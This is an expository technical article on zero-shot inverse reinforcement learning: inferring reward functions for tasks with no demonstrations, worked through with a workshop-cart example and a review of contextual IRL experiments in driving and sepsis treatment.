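# Zero-shot inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions for tasks with no expert demonstrations

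## Rewards, demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning

Zero-shot inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward function for a task that nobody has demonstrated. A reward function gives each state of the world, or each state and action, a number for how good it is for the task. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers this function from behaviour, usually from demonstrations, which are recorded attempts at a task by someone the learner assumes is good at it. This is hard even with many demonstrations. In the zero-shot case, the learner has only a task specification, such as a written instruction or a picture of the finished result, and whatever it has learned from other tasks. No single established method goes by this name, and the work that comes closest borrows most of its vocabulary from ordinary IRL.

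### States, actions and returns

Most IRL research describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. It also has a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

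A cart runs on a rail in a workshop, with a shelf at the left end and a workbench at the right. Driving left takes the cart to the shelf or keeps it there, and driving right does the same for the bench. The owner wants the cart at the bench, so the reward is 1 for each step it spends there and 0 for each step at the shelf. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a cart that starts at the shelf and always drives right gets a return of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. If it starts at the bench, it gets 10. A cart that starts at the shelf and alternates between the two ends gets about 4.7.

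The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a policy. The advantage of an action is the change in expected return from taking it once and then going back to the policy. If a cart at the shelf normally drives right, driving left once lowers the return from 9 to 8.1, so the advantage of "left" is −0.9. A policy is optimal exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage.

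Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return under a given reward function, while IRL infers the reward function from a policy or recordings of its behavior.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. The learner sees the expert's entire policy in the easier version, and a finite set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) in the more realistic one. In both versions, it must return a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

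When the reward depends on the state alone, a candidate reward qualifies if the expert's action leads to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action does. Oh derives this test in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison. Suppose the expert always drives the cart right. The test then requires the bench's value to be at least the shelf's, which simplifies to the reward at the bench being at least the reward at the shelf. Half of all possible pairs of rewards still satisfy this condition. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, where many rewards fit the same behavior, a key issue, and suggested picking a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

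Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more modest target: perform as well as the expert, whether or not the recovered reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. In driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

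μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The expected return is therefore w·μ(π). For the cart, with one feature for "at the shelf" and one for "at the bench", always driving right from the shelf gives feature expectations of (1, 9), so the return under the owner's weights of (0, 1) is 9. If a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to find out which weights are right.

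Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs reinforcement learning with those weights to get a new policy, which it adds to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. They tested it in a simulated highway with 15 features and five driving styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. Judged by eye, the algorithm reproduced each style. The weights mostly made sense, although the theory does not guarantee that they will. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the ramming style.

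Matching feature expectations has an ambiguity of its own, since many different policies can share the same totals. It also fits awkwardly with people, who are rarely optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by modelling the expert as random in a particular way. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average feature counts, they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond that match. Where actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has the form

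P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, θ is the vector of reward weights, and Z(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. A path whose reward is one unit higher is e times as likely, about 2.7, and five units make it about 148 times as likely. So the model expects mistakes but expects expensive ones to be rare. (Where outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, which makes the formula an approximation.)

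Learning means choosing the θ that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient of the log-probability is the expert's average feature counts minus the counts the model currently predicts. If the expert spends more miles on interstates than the model predicts, learning raises the weight on interstates. At the optimum, the two sets of counts are equal. The model also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because zero weights make all paths equally likely, which fits the demonstrations badly unless the expert wanders at random.

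### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

That zero reward is the simplest case of a general difficulty. If the reward is always zero, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A zero reward is therefore technically a correct answer to the problem as Ng and Russell posed it.

The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every return by ten and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number, called a "potential", to each state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance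 under reward transformations*, and also proved that positive rescaling and shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the MDP.

In one particular MDP there is more slack than that. The standard way to describe it is the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, as the set of rewards that give no action a positive advantage over the expert's policy. They also use an explicit recipe for its members, which for discounted tasks like the cart's reads

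r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

To build a feasible reward, choose any values V at all, then choose any penalties A that are zero for the expert's actions and zero or more for the rest. The cart has two values and two penalties to choose, and four rewards to fill in. Some candidates, for an expert who always drives right:

| Candidate reward | Shelf, left | Shelf, right | Bench, left | Bench, right | Advantage of "left" at shelf / bench | Feasible? |
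|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 / −0.9 | yes |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | yes |
| Ten times the owner's | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −9 / −9 | yes |
| Shaped, Φ = 10 at the bench, 0 at the shelf | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | −0.9 / −0.9 | yes |
| Fines for driving left | −1 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −1 / −100 | yes |
| Pays for the shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 / +0.9 | no |

The shaped reward gives a positive value for arriving at the bench and zero for being there, but it represents the same goal as the owner's reward. The row of fines is worrying because even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy cannot rule it out. It doesn't refer to the bench at all and only penalizes departures from what the expert did. Rescaling and shaping cannot turn the owner's reward into it, because they preserve the ratio between the two advantages in the last row-by-row comparison.

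How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data. If the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, the zero reward is ruled out, because it makes every action optimal and the expert would sometimes have driven left. All the remaining rewards then have the same optimal policies, so the ambiguity is harmless for computing an optimal policy in the same environment.

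Skalse and colleagues also found that a noisy expert reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. A maximum-entropy policy determines the reward up to shaping and up to moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. It also determines the scale, because how often the expert makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. If an expert slips equally often at the shelf and at the bench, the fine can't be 1 at one and 100 at the other. But the learner must know how the frequency of mistakes depends on the lost reward, and with real people it rarely does.

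More varied data narrows the set further. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that for noisy experts of this kind, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an additive constant. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they are. They keep only the rewards compatible with all the demonstrators, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale and excludes the zero reward. A reward that is the same everywhere remains in the set, so they need an extra criterion to choose a useful one.

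### Why not just copy the policy?

Behavioural cloning avoids these difficulties by copying the expert's actions directly. It trains a network to predict what the expert would do in each state, without using a reward. But if the owner of the workshop swaps the bench and the shelf, the copied policy, "always drive right", parks the cart at the shelf forever, for a return of 0. A learner that has the owner's reward function can run reinforcement learning again in the rearranged room, learn to drive left, and get a return of 9 from the same start.

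In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) also argue, in general terms, that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Abbeel and Ng appealed to the founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This benefit depends on recovering a suitable member of the feasible set, since the row of fines would send the cart right in the new room too. People can also inspect a reward, and the +0.23 on collisions is a clearer warning than the parameters of a cloned driving network would be.

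A reward recovered for one task does not cover a different one. Each of the five driving styles needed its own demonstration, which took only two minutes in the simulator, but the guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved requires far more data. With 15 features, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 1 on returns of at most 10, their formula gives about 19,000 trajectories for 95% confidence. The bound is clearly loose, since one trajectory per style was enough in practice. Metelli and colleagues proved that in the worst case any algorithm that learns the whole feasible set of rewards needs a number of samples that grows with the cube of the task's length and, in large problems, with the square of the number of states. This holds even when the learner may query the expert in any state, although the count includes the samples needed to learn the transitions.

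Collecting real data can also be slow. Ziebart and colleagues followed 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for 12 weeks and gathered over 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles of driving to fit one set of weights over 22 road features. Their model matched 79% of the distance of held-out trips, against 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route. The weights also apply to destinations that no driver in the training data visited, because Ziebart and colleagues treated the destination as known and assumed that drivers' preferences don't depend on it. An ambulance crew or a lorry driver avoiding low bridges would weigh the same roads differently, and this method would need recordings of their driving to learn their preferences.

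## What has to replace the missing demonstrations

With no recordings of the ambulance crew's driving, the reward function has to be inferred from the crew's description of the routes it wants and from the taxi records, which still contain a good deal of information about Pittsburgh's roads.

Stated exactly, the learner has N source tasks. Source task i comes with a specification cᵢ, which identifies the task, and data Dᵢ, which may be demonstrations, rewards, or videos that someone has labelled as successes and failures. The target task has a specification c* and no demonstrations. The learner must return a reward function for it:

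r̂ = F(c*; (c₁, D₁), …, (c_N, D_N))

F can be anything from a small linear formula to a large pretrained network. It outputs a reward, r̂, so an agent still has to find a policy that maximizes it. The reward inference is zero-shot however long the agent then trains on the target task with r̂.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that evaluate a robot's behaviour against a task specification, which can be language, a goal image, a structured goal or a reference demonstration. Only the first three can be used here, because the task has no demonstrations.

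### With no evidence, the prior is all there is

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the expert's actions as evidence that updates a reward prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions. If the expert took action aᵢ in state sᵢ, for a series of such pairs O, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

P(R | O) ∝ exp( α Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R) ) · P(R)

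Q*(s, a; R) is the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, when R is the reward. The number α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. With no observations, the sum has no terms, so the exponential equals 1 for every reward function and the posterior equals the prior.

The usual priors contain no information about which states have high reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for tasks where most states hardly matter, and a Beta distribution for tasks with a few goal states. Each of these draws every state's reward independently from the same distribution, so the average reward is the same in every state and every policy is optimal under it. These priors do no harm when there are demonstrations to update them, but on their own they are useless for choosing a policy. Ramachandran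 and Amir also built a more informed prior for adventure games, in which states that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have similar rewards. That prior still doesn't indicate which states have higher rewards.

So zero-shot IRL needs a more specific prior, which has to come from the source tasks. The learner's prior for the target task is its posterior after updating on everything except that task.

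### Acting on an uncertain reward

If the learner does have an informative prior, a result proved by Ramachandran and Amir applies: the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the mean reward, the average of all the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. This holds because, for a fixed policy and known transition probabilities, the return from a state is the sum of the rewards in all the states, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Averaging this sum over the candidate reward functions gives the same result as computing it with the mean reward, so the policy that maximises return under the mean reward also maximises expected return under uncertainty about the reward.

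A worked case shows what this does and doesn't buy. The workshop cart has a crate to deliver and enough battery for one trip. The owner wants the crate in one of four places, and past deliveries suggest these probabilities: workbench 0.4, paint booth 0.3, loading dock 0.2, scrap skip 0.1. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for any other, so the mean reward of each place is just its probability. The best policy drives to the workbench and succeeds 40% of the time. Better planning cannot raise that figure, because the cart already drives perfectly and lacks only the destination. The missing information is the entropy of the prior, −Σ p log₂ p, which comes to 1.85 bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Four equally likely places would need 2 bits, so the prior has supplied only 0.15.)

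Now the owner says, "Take it outside." That rules out the workbench and the paint booth, so the probability of the loading dock rises from 0.2 to two thirds and that of the skip from 0.1 to one third. The cart goes to the loading dock and succeeds 67% of the time. The hint doesn't change the 2 to 1 odds of dock against skip, which still depend entirely on past deliveries. If those came from a workshop that ships more than it scraps, and this one scraps more than it ships, the cart will drive to the wrong place most of the time.

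People also give hints carelessly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, handle this by treating an instruction as a choice that the speaker made among things they could have said. Their model needs the set of options and a "grounding function", which maps each option to robot behaviour. An instruction corresponds to all the trajectories that fit it, in equal proportions, and the probability that a person gives it grows exponentially with the average reward of those trajectories:

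P(instruction | R) ∝ exp( β · average R over the trajectories that fit )

Say the owner chooses between "inside" and "outside". If the crate belongs at the dock, the trajectories that fit "outside" have an average reward of 0.5, since half of them end at the skip, and those that fit "inside" have an average of 0. With β = 2, an owner who wants the dock says "outside" only e ≈ 2.7 times as often as "inside". After hearing "outside", the learner therefore assigns a probability of 36% to the dock, 26% to the workbench, 20% to the paint booth and 18% to the skip. The dock is still the most likely destination, but its probability is well below 67%. With β = 10, it rises back to 66%. The result also depends on which alternatives the owner had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can easily get these wrong when it doesn't observe them.

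The mean-reward theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are known and the same under every candidate reward. If the crate belongs at the dock only on days when the dock's door is open, the chance of getting there depends on which reward is the true one, and averaging the rewards loses that dependence. The theorem also assumes that the distribution over rewards stays fixed while the agent acts. If the cart had a bigger battery and an owner who said whether the crate was in the right place, it should try the four places in order of probability. It would need two trips on average and would always reach the right place eventually. The mean-reward policy would ignore the owner's replies and park at the workbench.

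Averaging also makes the scale of a reward matter, which it doesn't for a single task. If someone records the skip's reward as 10 where the others are 1, its mean becomes 1.0 and the cart heads for the skip, with a 10% chance of being right. That is the correct decision only if the skip really matters ten times as much and the 10 isn't an accident of notation. Anyone who pools rewards from different source tasks therefore has to put them on a common scale first.

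### How new is the target task?

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the owner says. How far a learner can generalize beyond its source tasks therefore depends on what is new about the target task, and people use "new" to mean very different things.

The mildest case is a new setting of known parameters, as when a cart that has learned to carry 5 kg and 15 kg loads gets one of 10 kg. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) addresses this case for policies. It linearly approximates how transitions and rewards change around a training setting, then uses the approximation to generate data for neighbouring settings. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019), Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues learn a map from such parameters to rewards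 and call success on unseen values "zero-shot transfer". The name is fair, but the success comes mostly from fitting a smooth function to nearby points.

A new combination of known parts requires more. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained a reward network on 1,004 household tasks with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". One test set has 236 tasks that combine familiar objects and locations in ways not seen in training, in houses the network has already seen. Another has 173 tasks in unfamiliar houses. Separate tests are useful because the network can fail on new combinations and new houses for unrelated reasons. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the linguists' term "systematicity" for recombining known parts, as when a robot that has learned to stack blocks builds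 a new arrangement. They distinguish it from "productivity", which in this example would mean building a taller stack than any in training.

A new task may also differ in kind from the source tasks. "Move the cup without waking anyone" depends on noise, and if noise never affected the reward in any source task, interpolating or recombining those tasks will not produce the right penalty for it. The information has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a language model trained on a lot of text about sleeping people. It is then hard to say how new the task is to the system as a whole.

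Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can improve generalisation across all problems, because the class of problems is so broad that a gain in some settings could mean a loss in others. The same applies to reward priors, since a prior that favours workbenches gets workbench tasks right at the expense of skip tasks. Kirk and colleagues also list variation in the reward function among the underexplored settings for benchmarks. Much of the evidence on zero-shot generalisation therefore concerns new levels, scenery or physics with the goal unchanged, so it is a poor guide to generalisation to new rewards.

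### What counts as recovering a reward

"Recovering" a reward function can mean at least three things. In the strictest sense, the learner returns the exact values of the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir call this estimation task "reward learning" and score it by the distance between the estimated and actual rewards. A weaker sense accepts any equivalent reward, one that differs from the true reward only by rescaling and shaping. The weakest requires only that an agent trained on the reward behaves well in the task at hand, which Ramachandran and Amir call "apprenticeship learning".

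In the crate example, the mean reward of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 leads to the best behaviour that the cart's information allows, even though it is not equivalent to any of the four possible true rewards.

Papers tend to switch between these meanings. Belogolovsky and colleagues write that their method can "quickly recover a reward mapping that explains the expert's behavior", and prove that when their training loss reaches zero, the expert's policy is optimal for the learned reward in every context. That condition alone does not rule out the all-zero reward. The weakest meaning is often good enough for a single task with an expert to copy. It is much less adequate when the learner must transfer what it learned to a task without an expert, because a reward made only of penalties is no use there.

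Inferred rewards are also harder to check in the zero-shot case, because there are no demonstrations to compare the trained agent with, as there are in ordinary IRL. The test needs either people to judge the behaviour or a benchmark whose true reward the learner never sees. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) learn to predict rewards from examples of behaviour with known rewards. They test this on a benchmark by training a policy on the inferred reward and scoring it with the hidden one. As Liang and colleagues point out for robots, a policy can fail because the reward is bad or because it was poorly trained on a good one.

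### Settings with similar names

Several established research areas sound like zero-shot IRL but give the learner quite different information, as a side-by-side comparison shows.

| Setting | What the learner gets about the target task | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | Many demonstrations | A reward |
| Few-shot IRL | One or a handful of demonstrations | A reward |
| Zero-shot imitation | Usually one demonstration | A policy, at once |
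| Zero-shot reinforcement learning | The reward, or samples of it | A policy, at once |
| Zero-shot IRL | A specification, no demonstration | A reward |

Few-shot IRL mostly means meta-IRL, which trains on demonstrations of many tasks so that it needs only a few demonstrations of a new one. It is the closest method to zero-shot IRL, and with no demonstrations of the new task, it has only the prior it learned from the training tasks.

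In zero-shot imitation the "zero" counts something else. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, define the problem as reproducing an expert's behaviour from a single trajectory that arrives at test time, with no reward, no further practice and no further updates to the network. Their agent first practises alone, setting itself goals and learning to reach them. When it sees a demonstration τ, it infers which goal g the demonstrator had:

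P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) · exp( Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g )

The sum is the reward the demonstration would have earned if g were the goal. Z_g measures how much reward the available trajectories earn for g in total. Subtracting its logarithm corrects for easy goals, such as the workshop door, which everyone who crosses the workshop passes but few set out to reach. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an influential earlier method without this correction systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy. For the crate, one demonstration that ends at the dock would supply nearly all of the 1.85 bits. The label "zero-shot imitation" isn't consistent, though, because Wantlin and colleagues also apply it to BC-Zero, a 2021 system that carries out new written instructions.

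Zero-shot reinforcement learning is given the reward and has to produce the behavior. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) sets the aim of training an agent without rewards or tasks so that it does well "on any reward function given at test time", with no extra training or planning. In practice the user often provides a sample of the reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure in which the user labels a small number of states with their rewards and a linear regression finds the weights z that make φ(s)·z fit the labels. The agent then runs the policy it has already learned for z. On a standard suite of simulated control tasks, one family of these methods reached about 80% of the performance of agents trained to convergence on each task. For the crate, the user would label the workbench 0, the paint booth 0, the dock 1 and the skip 0,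 and these labels would supply all 1.85 bits.

Zero-shot IRL produces a reward, which zero-shot reinforcement learning can then turn into behaviour. Both also use a reward prior. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that IRL "is not designed for" the zero-shot setting, but it extracts a distribution of reward functions from recorded behaviour to train its agent on, and this distribution is effectively a reward prior.

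Even in this better-established field, researchers haven't settled what counts as "zero-shot". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) points out that the usual definition rules out "substantial computation" at test time without specifying how much is substantial. The paper proposes a strict end point, "instant extraction", where the computation needed to get a policy doesn't grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. A method that searches through its stored behaviours falls into what the paper calls a fuzzy region.

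### Is it still inverse reinforcement learning?

Many researchers would not call reward learning without demonstrations IRL. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, describe the aim of IRL as recovering reward models "from expert demonstrations", and *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses the same criterion to separate IRL from learning from people's preferences. Jeon and colleagues call the whole field "reward learning" and reserve "IRL" for learning from demonstrations. Schwarzer and colleagues also distinguish between systems that infer a task from behaviour and systems that receive a direct specification. On this view, a system that turns an instruction into a reward isn't doing IRL, because it has no behaviour to infer the reward from.

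Others use the term IRL more broadly. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write that two standard ways of training language models on human preferences "can be viewed as IRL methods" because both infer underlying objectives from feedback. If learning from preferences counts as IRL, learning from an instruction might too. But their table of problem settings lists preference-based learning and IRL in separate rows, so the broad usage looks more like an analogy than a definition.

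The better argument for the name is that only the target task lacks demonstrations. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, and Fu and colleagues both call their methods IRL. They train a reward network on demonstrations of source tasks, then give it a new instruction and no demonstration at test time. If the source tasks share something with the target, such as what "to the kitchen" requires, their demonstrations are also evidence about the target's reward. Ziebart and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they applied taxi drivers' road preferences to destinations that nobody had visited, and no one disputes that their method was IRL.

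Fu and colleagues write that two earlier methods for turning language into rewards "do not perform IRL", because their training objectives aren't equivalent to matching the distribution of the expert's trajectories. One of the two trained a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Such a network outputs a reward, but an agent trained on it from scratch in a new environment isn't guaranteed to behave like the expert. Testing for that guarantee is more useful than checking whether a method has demonstrations, because the guarantee is what makes a reward worth having.

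By that test, "zero-shot IRL" fits systems that learn a reward from behaviour on the source tasks and then apply it to a new specification. It fits poorly when a pretrained vision-language model is simply asked for a score. Liang and colleagues call these newer systems reward models, and list IRL among the task-by-task methods that came before foundation models. In either case, the guarantees of ordinary IRL tie a reward to observed behaviour, so they extend to the target task only under an assumption about what the tasks share.

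### Checking a claim of "zero-shot"

A few questions settle most of what such a claim is worth:

- **What did the learner receive about the target task?** A goal image may be the last frame of a demonstration, and a few reward-labelled states may hand over the entire answer.
- **What had it already seen?** The source tasks are usually documented. The pretraining data of a large model often are not, and may contain the target task.
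- **Is the target a new parameter setting, a new combination or a new kind of task?** Evidence for one doesn't carry over to the next.
- **Did anyone adjust the reward on the target task?** Liang and colleagues ask researchers to state any fitting or test-time adaptation. Trying several prompts or thresholds and keeping the best one is fitting too.
- **Is the reward zero-shot, or the policy?** ReWiND, a reward model that reads instructions, can score a new task immediately, but an agent that learns from those scores still has to practise.
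- **Which meaning of "recover" did the test measure, and against what?** A trained policy that succeeds in one room shows that the reward was adequate there, not that it was the true one.
- **How well does the prior do alone?** The cart succeeds 40% of the time with no instruction at all, so a system that reports 45% has learned little from its instructions. Removing the specification, or swapping it for another task's, gives the baseline.

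## Learning a map from task specifications to rewards

Contextual IRL turns the assumption that tasks have something in common into a formula. Belogolovsky and colleagues describe each task by a context c, a vector of d numbers that are zero or more and add up to 1. The reward is

R(s) = cᵀWφ(s)

Here φ(s) lists k features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and W is a d × k table of weights that is the same for every task. Each row of W holds the reward weights for one pure task, and the context gives the proportions for mixing the rows. If the first row belongs to a driver who cares only about speed and the second to one who cares only about staying on the road, the context (0.7, 0.3) describes a driver who cares about both but mostly about speed. The context is the task specification, so a learner that knows W can compute the reward weights for a new task by multiplying its context by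 W.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

The learner sees contexts, each with a demonstration, and never sees a reward. Belogolovsky and colleagues choose W to minimise this loss:

L(W) = E[ max over π of cᵀW( μ(π) − μ(E) ) ]

μ(π) and μ(E) are the feature expectations of a policy π and of the expert in context c, and the average runs over contexts. To compute the loss, the learner takes its current guess at W, finds the best policy for the guessed reward in each context, and works out how much more than the expert that policy earns according to the guess. The answer is never negative, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates, and it is zero when none of them beats the expert.

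For a fixed context and policy, the expression inside the maximum is linear in W, so its graph is a plane. Taking the maximum over policies keeps the highest plane at each point, which gives a convex function made of flat pieces. An average of convex functions is also convex, so the loss is convex, and a learner that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

The bowl has creases where the best policy changes, and a crease has no single slope. The learner can use a subgradient there, which is the slope of any plane that touches the bowl at that point and lies nowhere above it. One context contributes a table whose entry in row i and column j is

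cᵢ × ( how much more of feature j the learner's policy collects than the expert's )

Subtracting a small multiple of this table from W lowers the weights on features the learner's policy collects too much of and raises the weights on those it collects too little of. The biggest changes are in the rows that matter most in that context.

A two-state example shows one subgradient step. An agent chooses once between going to A and going to B. In the context (1, 0), A has a reward of 3 and B has none. In (0, 1), B has a reward of 1 and A has none. The true rewards in a mixed context (c₁, c₂) are then 3c₁ for A and c₂ for B. The learner is given the positions of the zeros but has to estimate the two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. In the context (0.4, 0.6), its estimated rewards are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it goes to B, but the expert goes to A. The loss is 0.2, and the subgradient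 is −0.4 for a and +0.6 for b. A step of size 0.5 changes the weights to a = 1.2 and b = 0.7. The estimated rewards are now 0.48 for A and 0.42 for B, so the learner goes to A, as the expert does.

The full algorithm repeatedly draws a context, observes the expert, solves the reinforcement learning problem for the current W, updates W and rescales it. It returns the average of its guesses for W. One trajectory per context is enough because the errors from using a single trajectory average out over many updates.

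After T contexts, the loss is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations. The kind of update step determines how the constant depends on the size of W. With multiplicative updates, which require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, the constant grows only with the square root of log(dk). With a discount of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 1 on returns of at most 10, the formula gives about 1,800 demonstrations for 9 weights and about 8,400 for 35,000 weights.

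The bound is seriously limited because the loss measures returns with the learner's own W. A small loss means that the expert does well under the learned reward, not that an agent trained on the learned reward does well under the true one. For instance, a reward that is the same in every state has a loss of zero.

Belogolovsky and colleagues also analyse an ellipsoid method whose guarantee concerns the true reward. The method keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be right and acts on the weights at its centre. In each new context, the expert checks whether the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one and gives a demonstration only if it is. Each demonstration cuts the ellipsoid in half, so the number of failures is at most of order d²k² log(dk/((1 − γ)ε)), even if an adversary picks the contexts. But an expert must grade the agent on every new task. If the expert can only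 judge single actions and supply sample trajectories, the bound grows with 1/ε² again.

### The driving and sepsis experiments

Belogolovsky and colleagues first tested their methods on toy problems. On a grid of 12 cells, with contexts that expressed preferences among the cells, they compared contextual IRL with the obvious alternative of making the context part of the state and running ordinary IRL on the enlarged problem. The alternative took more time per step as the number of contexts grew, while contextual IRL's time per step stayed flat.

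The second test was a driving simulator with a three-lane highway and features for speed, staying on the road and collisions. A context could describe an ambulance, which may leave the road to go faster, or a bus, which should avoid collisions and driving off-road. All the methods eventually matched the expert's return in contexts they had not trained on. The subgradient method needed fewer demonstrations than the ellipsoid method, although in theory it should need more. However, it was allowed to reuse old demonstrations, which the theory doesn't cover.

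The third test used a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built from hospital records in the MIMIC-III database. The context held patient facts that stay fixed during treatment, such as age. The state held changing measurements such as blood pressure, and the actions were doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Belogolovsky and colleagues constructed the reward themselves, so the true reward was known. Contextual IRL earned nearly the expert's full return on new patients, although it often chose different actions. Training it on one 40-step trajectory per patient instead of the expert's exact feature expectations lowered the return by less than 0.5%. Behavioural cloning copied the expert almost perfectly on the training patients but did badly on new ones until it had far more data. The comparison somewhat favours contextual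 IRL, which could plan with the simulator's true transition probabilities, while the cloning network received only a compressed description of them.

The last test used real treatment records for 14,591 patients, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Seven numbers described each patient, and the learner had to predict which of five vasopressor dose ranges the clinicians chose in each four-hour period.

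| Method | Agreement with clinicians on new patients |
|---|---|
| Contextual IRL, neural network in place of cᵀW | 83.7% |
| Behavioural cloning, neural network | 73.1% |
| Contextual IRL, linear | 45.2% |

The linear version, which has the convexity proof and the sample-complexity bound, came last by a wide margin. The neural version did well, but the clinicians' true reward is unknown, so the test could only count how often its actions matched theirs. In the simulator, that count had been a poor guide to the return. Every test patient was new to the learner, so the test is zero-shot in our sense. But these patients came from the same population as the training patients, so the experiment gives little evidence about patients unlike any in the records.

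### Perfect on every source task and wrong on the next

In the example with A and B, suppose that a perfect expert demonstrates only the two pure tasks, going to A in the context (1, 0) and to B in (0, 1). Any positive a and b, including a = b = 1, fit both choices with zero loss, no matter how many times the expert repeats them. In the context (0.4, 0.6), the true rewards are 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B, but a learner with a = b = 1 goes to B and gets half the reward it would have gotten from A.

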